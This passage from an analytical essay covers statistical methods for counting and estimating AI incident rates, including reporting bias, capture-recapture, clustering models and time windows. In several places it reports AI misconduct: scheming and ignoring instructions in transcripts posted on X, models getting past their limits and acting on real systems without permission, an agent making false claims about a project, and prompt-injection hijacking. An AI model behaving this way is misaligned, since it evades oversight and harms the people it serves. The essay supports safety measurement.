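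Rates are harder to estimate for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't report how often they try. The team looked at cyberattacks that used AI against large financial firms. In Verizon's yearly breach reports, breaches at large financial and insurance organisations fell from 117 in one year to 50 in the next, while the total for organisations of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. The team suspects that the fall reflects noise and changes in who contributes data to Verizon. The figures also don't identify which attacks used AI. The team declined to classify the trend, which seems right.

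### Checking news reports against mandatory ones

Public databases mostly collect news stories, so it would be useful to know how closely the stories track the incidents. California's reporting rules make it possible to check this for self-driving cars. Every company that tests them on public roads must report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year.

Raaj, Sophia Abraham and their co-authors compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's records of self-driving incidents. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because news takes time to appear, the team also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199,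 with a shift of two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant correlation.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from the way public-health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and each depends on the level of incidents and its recent trend. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. (The paper counts 85 months of overlap, although the dates it gives span only 74.)

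Sparse data explain part of the low correlation between news-based records and the full count. If a database keeps a random share r of the incidents in a steady Poisson process, the expected correlation between its monthly count and the full count is only √r. For a random tenth of the incidents, that is 0.32. The observed correlation of 0.123 is lower, but with about 74 months of data the typical error is around 0.11, so the gap could be chance.

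The Cruise case is clearer evidence that the news record isn't a random sample. When the company suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its reported collisions fell almost to zero. But the average level of incidents in the database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, as the press covered the story. A monitor who relied on the news would have seen a growing problem when the cars were no longer on the road.

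Raaj's team also used the state's mileage figures to calculate a rate. The database has 39 incidents for the 23.4 million autonomous miles driven between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. This rate fell by 0.023 a month on average, which the team interprets as a sign that the counts reflect growing use rather than growing risk. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Over four years it would add up to about 1.1 incidents per million miles, two thirds of the average rate, so we can't tell from the data whether the rate improved a lot or not at all. The mileage also doesn't quite match the incidents, because some of them happened outside California.

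The team concludes that no statistical model can recover the true phases from the database alone, and recommends a panel of experts. To illustrate, they used the news reports to work out when companies entered and left California, and identified the main turning points as Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. Knowing which companies are operating helps, but the team's reasoning assumes that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on mileage. An analyst who wants to find out whether the cars have become more dangerous can't assume this.

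### Deepfakes and a weak measure of exposure

No official count exists for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Raaj's team applied the same approach to 296 deepfake incidents in the database from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by "stars" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like or want to find again. The team added up the stars of eight deepfake projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months.

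After adjusting for exposure and for Google searches about deepfakes, the study found that risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, while the raw count surged only in 2023. The study describes deepfakes as "endemic and unmitigated". Its six-phase rules would have given the label "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers overrode them because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

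The jump still appeared after many changes to the model, including half-lives of 6 and 12 months. But every version used GitHub stars, so these checks can't show whether stars are a good measure. A star doesn't correspond to a deepfake, and most people who use a commercial app never visit GitHub. Suppose stars doubled while deepfakes rose tenfold and incidents fivefold. Incidents per star would rise to 2.5 times their old level, while incidents per deepfake would fall by half.

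The search adjustment is meant to remove the effect of publicity on reporting, but a real wave of fraud also makes people search for deepfakes, so the adjustment could remove some of the increase that the analyst is trying to measure. The team accepts that the result describes how reporting changed relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

### Correcting for late reports

Incident counts for recent months are too low because some incidents haven't been reported yet. The usual correction, called nowcasting, estimates the missing incidents from past reporting delays. If a share F of incidents is normally reported within 30 days, the analyst divides the count for a day 30 days ago by F.

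Raaj's team fitted a distribution to the delays between self-driving incidents and the news reports about them. The median delay is about 17 days, and the distribution has a very long tail. Under this distribution, 59% of reports appear within 30 days, 74% within 90 days and 88% within a year. If 3 incidents are known 30 days after they happened, the corrected count is 3 / 0.59, or about 5. The correction multiplies the chance error along with the count, so the result is less precise than an actual count of 5 would be.

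It also assumes that delays stay the same. If journalists slow down, the corrected figures for recent months will be too low, and the system will seem to have improved. Editors add a further delay between the news story and the database. In September 2026, the newest entries in the AI Incident Database included the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to follow his wife, which a local station had reported in October 2022. They also included an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan. The totals for 2022 and 2024 are evidently still growing.

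Nowcasting can only recover incidents that will eventually be reported. For those that never will be, the analyst needs a different kind of evidence.

### Using the overlap between two sources

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. The method, called capture-recapture, also works for incidents. Suppose an automated monitor finds 60 of the agent's incidents in a year, customers report 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 24 of the 40 that customers reported, which suggests that it catches 60% of all incidents. The estimated total is then

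60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different incidents, so about 24 escaped both.

The calculation requires the two sources to be independent, and they rarely are. Suppose that 200 incidents happened. Half were conspicuous, and each source had a 70% chance of finding any one of them. The other half were obscure, and each source had a 10% chance of finding any one of those. Each source would find about 80 incidents and 50 would be on both lists, which gives an estimate of 128. The conspicuous incidents create a large overlap, which makes both sources look more complete than they are. The estimate can also be too high. If the company repairs the damage whenever its monitor raises an alarm, customers will have little reason to report those incidents, and the overlap will be small.

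Public databases are poorly suited to this method because they draw on the same news reports. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents. They found 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. They warn that these duplicates can't show how many events went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and none is a random sample.

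In Kumar and colleagues' records, the share of incidents that caused real harm depends heavily on the choice of sources. Among cases in which a generative AI agent had itself acted, 24% had caused real harm, and most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers. The figure was 40% after they left out the ten websites that supplied the most records. They point out that neither number measures how often agents cause harm, and that they have no data on how many agents are in use.

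### Random audits and bounds

Reviewing a simple random sample of the agent's tasks avoids the problem of dependent sources, but it is very inefficient when incidents are rare. If reviewers read 100,000 tasks that the monitor didn't flag and find no incidents, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 30 missed incidents per million unflagged tasks.

The company can get a better estimate by sampling only the tasks where incidents are possible. Suppose only 10,000 of its million monthly tasks give the agent permission to delete or share customers' data. Reviewers who read a random 2,000 of these will find about a fifth of the incidents, so multiplying their count by five gives an estimate of the total. If there were 10 incidents a month, they would find only two on average, so the company would need to combine many months of samples. The reviewers must also be able to recognise an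 incident from the log, which is doubtful if the only evidence is the agent's own account.

When none of this is possible, the company can still put bounds on the true rate, which is the recorded rate divided by r. If r is between 40% and 80%, a recorded rate of 4 per million means a true rate between 5 and 10 per million. More data would make the recorded rate more precise but would not narrow the range that comes from not knowing r.

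Bounds on a change work in the same way. If the monitoring caught 80% of incidents before the update and at least 60% after it, the new rate is at most 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.6, or 53%, of the old one. The company could then rule out worse monitoring as the whole explanation for the fall, but not chance, because the interval for the ratio of recorded rates already reached 139%, and allowing for missed incidents raises its upper end to about 185%.

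### What the public counts show

The most quoted figures come from the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the Poisson model, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance. But better reporting could explain the entire rise if the database caught fewer than 64% of eligible incidents in 2024 (233 / 362 = 0.64). Mengesha and colleagues think it catches only a fraction of incidents.

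The database's coverage also depends on a small number of people. Of its 5,866 submissions, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932. If a handful of them spent more time on submissions in 2025, the total would have gone up.

The OECD's monitor, which uses software to search the news in many languages, has much higher counts. Its count reached 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. But the software groups articles only within a four-day window, so a story that stays in the news can be counted as several incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm in the US. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. For data like these, the "reporting probability" is the average number of entries per incident, and it can be greater than one.

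A survey has a known denominator, the number of organisations that responded. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations whether they had experienced AI incidents, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations but no more widespread. The answers depend on what managers knew and were willing to admit, and the survey doesn't measure how much more the organisations used AI in 2025.

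The group behind the Loss of Control Observatory searches social media instead of the news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) draws on more than 183,420 transcripts that people posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The group looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. After scoring the posts and removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

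Comparing incidents with discussion is a sensible check on whether people had simply become more interested in the subject. Taken at face value, incidents rose 2.9-fold relative to discussion. But the number of posts doesn't measure how much people used AI agents, and the paper's headline comparison doesn't adjust for use. If X users tripled their use of agents on their computers in those months, the rate per task may not have changed. Users may also have become more likely to post screenshots once such posts began to attract attention. The transcripts are better evidence that these behaviours happen outside laboratories than of how quickly they are spreading. Links to shared chats are more reliable than screenshots, which people can fake.

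Companies have started to disclose their own agent incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes several cases that surfaced within a few weeks, reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute. In each, an advanced model got past the limits set for it and acted on real systems without permission. These disclosures show that such failures occur, but to calculate a rate, an outsider would also need to know how many times agents ran with similar access and what share of those runs anyone checked. A cluster of disclosures could mean that a model is worse, or that one company's announcement prompted others to search their old logs.

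### The falling ratio of incidents to use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to build the equivalent of deaths per mile driven for advanced AI. Their incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and reports and enforcement actions disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages, the amount of text that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index rose to 19.3 times its starting value, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

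To test this, they recalculated the ratio without each data series in turn, and it ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 value. When they also left out pairs of series, 44 of the 45 combinations they tried showed a fall. The fall therefore doesn't depend on any single source, but its size depends heavily on the denominator. Database incidents per dollar of business spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. OpenAI's enforcement actions and reports per ChatGPT message, the only comparison within one company, were still at 87.5% of their 2024 level in 2025.

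Leaving out one series at a time also can't detect a bias that most of them share. Journalists, volunteer editors and courts can handle only a limited number of cases. If use grows 19-fold and they can process only four times as many incidents, the ratio of recorded incidents to use will fall by about 80% even if AI systems are exactly as unreliable as before. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting dominates the database series.

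Company enforcement data have a different bias, because counts of banned accounts and removed content include harm that the company prevented and rise when it invests in finding violations. This would make the true fall in harm larger than the measured one. Trout and colleagues regard their conclusion as "directional but not definitive". That seems fair for the claim that use has grown faster than recorded incidents. The further claim that systems have become more reliable per use holds only if the probability of an incident being reported has not fallen to a fifth of its old level, and nobody has measured that probability.

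### When the count becomes a target

Thinning also creates a problem for anyone who rewards low incident counts. Suppose two companies each run a million tasks a month. The first has 10 incidents and finds 90% of them, while the second has 20 and finds 30%, so the first records 9 incidents and the second records 6. An insurer that sets premiums by recorded incidents would charge the first company more, although it is safer and more careful. That company could get the lower premium by cutting its detection rate to 50%, which would reduce its recorded incidents to about 5 and would probably cost less than making the agent more reliable.

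Incentives to report can also push counts up. Sidhu and colleagues mention that the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage people to submit reports. This is good for coverage, but the count then depends partly on how well the leaderboard works.

One remedy is to measure detection separately. A regulator or insurer could plant known test incidents in a company's system and check how many the monitoring finds, or have outsiders audit a random sample of logs. It could also penalise a company more for an incident that someone else discovers than for one that the company reports. Raaj's team suggests protecting companies from liability when they disclose near misses. That should bring in more reports, which would at first look like a surge in incidents. Voluntary reporting has limits, though. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA has long collected confidential reports on aviation safety,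 and that it warns users that the data can't show how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common.

### What the reporting laws provide

Mandatory reporting reduces a company's freedom to stay silent, but most of the new AI laws supply only part of what a rate needs.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Does it supply exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
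| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same kinds of incident as SB 53 | Not compared here | No |
| US federal crash-reporting order | Crashes of automated vehicles above set thresholds | Not compared here | No |
| California's rules for testing self-driving cars | Collisions, plus autonomous miles driven | 10 days for collisions, yearly for miles | Yes |

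The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws on advanced models don't require public disclosure either. Outsiders may therefore lack even the incident count, which is the numerator of the rate.

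High reporting thresholds also make rates hard to estimate, because a law that covers only catastrophic harm and loss of control may produce a count of zero for years. The rule of three can turn a zero into an upper limit on the rate, but only if the exposure is known and any incident would almost certainly be reported. The EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, but it does not specify a method. Regulators could use that duty to ask providers to include in every report how many tasks of the relevant kind the system carried out and what share of those tasks they checked.

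## Incidents that come in clusters

The intervals so far assume that incidents are unrelated, which is often wrong for AI systems. For example, if one faulty release caused eight of the 10 incidents in the month before the update, those 10 incidents would be much weaker evidence about the agent's usual rate than 10 unrelated ones, even if the log were complete.

### Why AI incidents arrive together

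Copies of an AI model share its flaws, and a faulty update can reach every customer within minutes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists other shocks that can hit a whole fleet of agents at once, such as a new prompt-injection technique (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) or a compromised software component that many agents depend on. It models these shocks separately from contagion, in which harm at one agent raises the risk at others, as when an exploit spreads through a shared tool.

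Contagion can also happen within a single task. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file. The output of that edit then misleads the agent about what to fix next.

Reports can cluster even when incidents don't. After a newspaper reports that an agent deleted a customer's database, other customers may check their own files and report losses from months earlier. The log then shows a surge in reports, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

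### Testing for overdispersion

Clustering causes overdispersion, a variance larger than the mean. The usual check is Fisher's dispersion test, from 1950. For counts from k periods with equal exposure, R Documentation's *fpois* gives the test statistic as

D = (k − 1) × variance / mean

If the counts are Poisson, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is k − 1. A much larger D is evidence of overdispersion.

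The company has only two counts, 10 and 4. Their mean is 7 and their variance is 18, so D is 2.57 and the p-value is 0.11. The earlier comparison of the two rates gave the same p-value, because D is the square of the ratio used there. With only two counts, the company can't tell whether the rate changed or whether incidents cluster at an unchanged rate.

With a year of monthly counts, the test rejects the Poisson model at the 5% level if the sample variance is at least 1.8 times the sample mean. It will usually reject the model if the true variance is four times the mean, but if the true variance is only 1.5 times the mean, it will fail to reject the model more than two thirds of the time.

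*A note on goodness of fit testing for the Poisson distribution* (Khurodze and Roberts, 2025) found that Fisher's test is good at detecting counts that follow a negative binomial distribution, but that general goodness-of-fit tests are much better at detecting some other realistic alternatives. Passing Fisher's test therefore doesn't prove that counts are Poisson, since a distribution can have the wrong shape and still have a variance close to its mean.

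A simple correction multiplies the Poisson variance by an estimated factor. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, estimates such a factor for each year and uses it to widen the limits beyond which a unit's number of deaths counts as unusual. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends such corrections only as a last resort, after a search for missing explanatory variables. The company should first check whether its bad months had a common cause, such as a faulty release or a new group of customers, which it may be able to fix.

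### When the rate varies

The *negative binomial* distribution describes counts whose underlying rate differs between periods or between customers. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, applied it to repeated accidents. Each period's expected count comes from a gamma distribution with mean m, and the actual count is then Poisson. The result is

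P(N = n) = [Γ(a + n) / (n! Γ(a))] × (a / (a + m))^a × (m / (a + m))^n

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, so that Γ(a) = (a − 1)! for whole numbers. The setting a measures how alike the periods are. The variance is m + m²/a, so a very large a brings back the Poisson model. The gamma distribution also served as a prior earlier, but there it described an analyst's uncertainty about one fixed rate. Here the rate really does differ from month to month.

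If the company expects 10 incidents in an average month and a is 10/3, the variance is 40. The probability of 4 or fewer incidents in a month is then 19%, compared with 3% under the Poisson model, so the second month of the running example would not be unusual.

Extra traffic within a month gives a more precise estimate of that month's rate, but that rate may be above or below the long-run rate. When a = 10/3, an estimate of the long-run rate from a single month has a typical error of at least 55%, however many tasks the agent completes, so the company needs data from more months to reduce the error further.

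Differences between customers make the counts *per customer* overdispersed, but the sum of independent Poisson counts is itself Poisson. If the same customers do the same amount of work every month, the monthly total can look Poisson even when a few of them have most of the incidents.

A *Cox process*, named after the statistician David Cox, is more general. The rate can follow any random path, and once that path is given, incidents arrive as a Poisson process. If M is the expected count that results from a particular path, then

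P(N = n) = the average of e^(−M) M^n / n! over all possible values of M

and the variance of N is the average of M plus the variance of M. Suppose conditions are normal in three months out of four, with 7 expected incidents, while in the fourth a supplier's faulty component raises the number to 19. The average is again 10. The variance of M is 27, so the count has a variance of 37, nearly the same as in the negative binomial example. The negative binomial is the special case in which M has a gamma distribution. (A rate that moves slowly in one direction calls for the models in the next section.)

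### When one incident triggers another

In both models so far, an incident has no effect on later ones. In a *Hawkes process*, each incident temporarily raises the rate. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), in *Hawkes Processes*, give the common version as

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where λ₀ is the baseline rate and the sum covers all past incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the rate by α, and the increase then fades at speed β. Over its whole lifetime, the increase leads directly to η = α/β further incidents on average. This number is called the branching ratio.

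Suppose each incident triggers 0.5 further ones on average. An incident that arises on its own leads to 0.5 others, those lead to 0.25 more, and so on. The average cluster contains 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 incidents, so the long-run rate is twice the baseline rate of incidents that arise on their own. In general, if the baseline rate is λ₀ and each incident triggers η others on average, with η < 1, the long-run rate is λ₀ / (1 − η).

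Clusters start as a Poisson process, so the variance of the total count is the expected number of clusters multiplied by the average *squared* cluster size. When η is 0.5, cluster sizes have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so the average square is 4 + 2² = 8. Over a long period t, the count has a mean of 2λ₀t and a variance of 8λ₀t, four times the variance of a Poisson count with the same mean. Laub and colleagues give the general formula for the variance as λ₀t / (1 − η)³, so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 / (1 − η)².

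| Further incidents triggered by each incident (η) | Long-run rate relative to baseline | Variance relative to mean | Independent incidents that 10 clustered ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 0.4 |

If η is 1 or more, each cluster grows without limit on average. This can happen only for a limited time, for example between the publication of an exploit and the release of a fix. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, warns that the usual fitting methods hide such episodes because they assume a constant η below 1. In his simulations, η was normally 0.65 but rose to 1.35 for a short period. The usual fit gave a typical estimate of 0.96, which wrongly suggests a system permanently close to runaway growth.

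### What clustering does to the running example

Suppose that the company's incidents follow a Hawkes process with η = 0.5 and that every cluster ends within the month it starts. If s is the expected number of clusters, the probability of n incidents is

P(N = n) = s (s + ηn)^(n−1) e^(−(s + ηn)) / n!

Applying Garwood's method to this formula instead of the Poisson one gives a new interval for the first month's 10 incidents:

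| Model | 95% interval for the rate per million tasks |
|---|---|
| Poisson | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| Hawkes, η = 0.5 | 1.9 to 27.0 |

The interval is almost twice as wide. The standard deviation of the difference between the two months also doubles, so the ratio of the difference to its standard deviation falls from 1.60 to 0.80 and the p-value rises from 0.11 to 0.42. To detect a true 60% cut with 80% probability, the company would need about a year of data on each side of the update instead of three months.

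A clean record also supports a weaker claim when incidents cluster. A million tasks without an incident still show that clusters start fewer than 3 times per million tasks, but with two incidents per cluster, the upper limit on the incident rate is 6 per million.

These calculations treat η as known, but ten incidents are far too few to estimate it. Accounting for this uncertainty would widen the interval further.

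### Evidence from AI agents

Yan and colleagues tested whether knowing an agent's recent errors helps predict its next ones. They searched their first dataset, AgentLogs, which contains records of coding agents working on GitHub, for invalid actions and false statements about the project. In one session, the agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, and three minutes later it reported that a piece of setup was missing when it was actually there.

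They fitted two models to the earlier sessions and compared their predictions on 78 later ones, which contained 52 incidents. Both models accounted for the project, the session's age and, where known, the type of AI model. The Hawkes-type model also used the session's earlier errors, whose influence faded over a few minutes.

The second dataset came from ODCV-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work under conflicting goals and constraints. It has no timestamps, so the models predicted whether each decision would contain a technical failure, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Of the 9,017 decisions, 270 contained one.

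| Prediction | Gain from using past incidents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, when incidents occur | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs, when they occur and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A nat is a unit of log-likelihood. A gain of 10 nats means the observed timing was about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely under the model with history as under the other model. Spread over 52 incidents, this is a modest improvement of about 21% per incident.

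Past incidents improved prediction in both datasets, but Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory. The AgentLogs labels are provisional, and the team left out every session whose record was incomplete because an action or claim was unresolved. They had already tried other models and another split of the same data, and the intervals don't account for these earlier attempts or for errors in the labels. The earlier split had only 26 test sessions with 20 incidents, and its result for timing was inconclusive, with a gain of 1.9 nats and a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5.

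Even in the larger test set, only 23 incidents followed an earlier one in the same session, and all 23 came from eight sessions. Those sessions may simply have been difficult. Yan and colleagues list hidden task difficulty among the other possible causes of clustering.

### Contagion or hidden differences?

Suppose 90% of sessions are easy and average 0.1 errors each, 10% are hard and average 2, and errors never cause other errors. About half of the sessions with at least one error will be hard, so an analyst who sees an error should expect more to follow. Past errors predict future errors because they are evidence that the session is hard.

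Counts alone often can't show whether incidents cluster because of differences between individuals or because of contagion. *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016) recounts that Greenwood and Yule started from differences between individuals, while Eggenberger and Pólya started from contagion in 1923. Both pairs arrived at the same distribution, whose best-known form is the negative binomial, and the mathematician William Feller later pointed out the coincidence. A good negative binomial fit is therefore no evidence for either explanation.

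Exact incident times don't always distinguish contagion from differences between customers either. If customers' rates follow a gamma distribution, an analyst who has seen n incidents from a customer in exposure E should expect a rate of (a + n) / (b + E), the posterior average from earlier. A contagious process in which each customer's actual rate followed this formula, rising with every incident, would produce every pattern of incidents with the same probability as the gamma model does.

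Some statistical evidence of contagion, where one incident makes others more likely, is possible with strong assumptions and plenty of data. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) used 104 years of company defaults, averaging 40 a year. The paper first let the default probability vary from year to year with the economic environment, then checked whether adding contagion improved the fit. For all companies together, the fit improved when each default added to the risk for others, but improved little when a single default switched contagion fully on. The evidence was weaker for the safest companies, which averaged about two defaults a year. Few AI systems will have a record this long.

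Timestamps are more useful if contagion fades quickly, because a hard session stays hard while the effect of an error wears off. But the analyst has to allow for a changing baseline. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) tested artificial data in which the baseline shifted but no event triggered another. A Hawkes model fitted to these data gave an η close to 1 for almost the whole 14-year period. Sornette reduces this problem by using the data to decide whether a cluster is a burst of contagion or a surge from outside. In his simulations, fewer than 1% of outside surges were then mistaken for contagion, though the method can fail if the analyst assumes the wrong fading time.

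Experiments give clearer answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models keep a running total of numbers over many turns. They replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Hidden difficulty can't explain this, because the researchers decided where the errors went. Recent models that reason before answering did not show the effect.

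But reasoning may not remove the problem in every setting. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that seeing failed attempts lowered performance by 10–20%. The models tended to make errors similar in structure to the ones they had seen, and outside feedback did not fully prevent this.

A company could run a similar experiment on its own agent. When monitoring detects the first error in a session, the company could restart the agent with a clean history in a random half of cases. Fewer later errors in the restarted sessions than in the others would be evidence of contagion. To detect a faulty release, the company could give each update to a random half of customers first and check whether incidents rise only among those customers.

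### Counting root causes

A practical way to deal with clusters is to investigate each incident and count the underlying causes. A faulty release then counts once, however many customers it affects. In the Hawkes model, incidents that no earlier incident triggered form a Poisson process, so the standard interval applies to them.

Suppose the company traces its 10 incidents to five causes. Garwood's interval for a count of five is 1.6 to 11.7 causes per million tasks. If each cause leads to two incidents on average, the interval is 3.2 to 23.3 incidents per million, somewhat narrower than the 1.9 to 27.0 from the incident count alone. If the 4 incidents after the update had two causes, the coin-toss test comparing five causes with two gives a p-value of 0.45, which is almost no evidence of an improvement.

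When an investigation can't establish the cause of an incident, a fitted Hawkes model can give the probability that it arose on its own. This is the baseline rate divided by the total rate when the incident occurred. If the baseline is 0.3 incidents a day and recent incidents have raised the total rate to 0.6, the probability is one half. Adding up these probabilities for all the incidents gives an estimate of the number of independent causes, but the estimate is only as accurate as the fitted baseline and fading time.

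The method also depends on how broadly the company defines a cause. It could attribute the same ten deletions to ten misunderstood instructions, to one flaw in how the agent reads instructions, or to the training that produced the flaw. At the broadest level, every failure of a model has the same cause. The company has to choose a level before it counts, just as it has to define an incident first.

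Counting causes also leaves out how many incidents each cause produces. If an update stops some errors from causing later ones and lowers η from 0.5 to 0.2, incidents fall by 37.5%. Customers would benefit, but the new measure would show no improvement because the number of causes stays the same. The company should therefore also report the average number of incidents per cause.

That average can be very hard to estimate when a few causes produce most of the incidents. Suppose that 99 causes in 100 lead to a single incident each and the other one leads to 500. The average is about six incidents per cause, but a year with 60 causes has a 55% chance of including none of the large ones. An insurer that used such a year to price the next year's policy would expect 60 incidents, when the long-run average for 60 causes is about 360.

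## Estimating and forecasting a rate that changes over time

The company in the running example needs months of counts to confirm a 60% cut in incidents. By then, the older counts may come from a version of the agent, or a set of customers, that the company no longer has.

### What moves the rate

Several things can change a deployed system's incident rate:

- updates that the company makes and logs
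- unannounced changes by a supplier to a model or service
- new users, or old users with new kinds of work
- attackers who learn which tricks succeed
- changes to safeguards, such as a filter or an approval step

A company's change log usually covers its own updates and safeguards, but not its suppliers, users or attackers. The log for Zara, the interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied, lists 27 dated groups of code changes between late March and the end of August, and three releases that changed how the agent behaved in real interviews. Zara ran on models with fixed version names, so the supplier's public model launches did not affect it. But a supplier can change what it serves without changing the version name, and the log covered only the code, not settings kept elsewhere.

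The rate can also change within hours. Stanford HAI reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced antisemitic language and praise for Hitler in July 2025, shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text responses. An incident rate for all of July would have averaged the spike with the ordinary days and the suspension.

### A Poisson process with a moving rate

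The Poisson process can accommodate a changing rate. Let λ(t) be the rate at point t, where t counts the tasks completed so far. Over E tasks, the expected number of incidents is the area under the curve:

M = ∫₀ᴱ λ(t) dt

The probability of n incidents is then e^(−M) M^n / n!, the usual Poisson formula with mean M. This holds because the work can be divided into pieces so short that the rate hardly changes within each one. Each piece has a Poisson count, the counts are independent, and a sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson.

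A total that looks Poisson is therefore no evidence that the rate was steady. If a hundred identical customers all saw the same decline in incidents over a year, their yearly totals would have a variance equal to their mean, just as they would at a constant rate. (This does not hold for a Cox process, in which the path of the rate is itself random.)

When the rate changes over time, n / E estimates M / E, the average past rate weighted by exposure. Suppose the agent's rate was 12 incidents per million tasks for three months, at a million tasks a month, and then 4 per million for three months, at three million tasks a month. The company should expect 36 incidents in each three-month period, or 72 in 12 million tasks, which is 6 per million. The agent never had that rate, and a customer who starts today should expect 4 per million.

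Monthly counts contain more information than the total, but a gradual trend is still easy to miss. If the expected monthly count falls steadily from 9.5 to 4 over a year, the variance of the monthly counts is about 1.5 times their mean. Fisher's dispersion test will usually overlook that much extra variation, partly because it ignores the order of the months. (Tests that use the order, and alarms for sudden shifts, come in the next section.)

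### How far back to look

The simplest way to estimate a changing rate is to use only recent data. A longer window makes the estimate more precise but also more out of date.

The agent whose expected count fell by 0.5 a month until it reached 4 had a million tasks every month. An average over its last w months overestimates the current rate by 0.25 × (w − 1), because the earlier months had higher rates. The average also has a chance error of √(average rate / w). The total error below is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors.

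| Window | Average rate in the window | Too high by | Chance error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 5.25 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 6.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 2.9 |

A window of about three months is right here. With the expected 81 incidents, Garwood's interval for the full year would be 5.4 to 8.4 per million, which excludes the current rate of 4. Because that interval is narrow, the full year would look the most reliable to anyone who assumed a steady rate.

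If the rate is λ and changes by d per month, the best window is roughly

w = (2λ / d²)^(1/3)

months, which gives 3.2 in this example. If the rate fell by only 0.1 a month, the best window would be about nine months. The difficulty is that the company doesn't know d, and a record too noisy to reveal the current rate will usually be too noisy to reveal its slope.

### Letting old data fade

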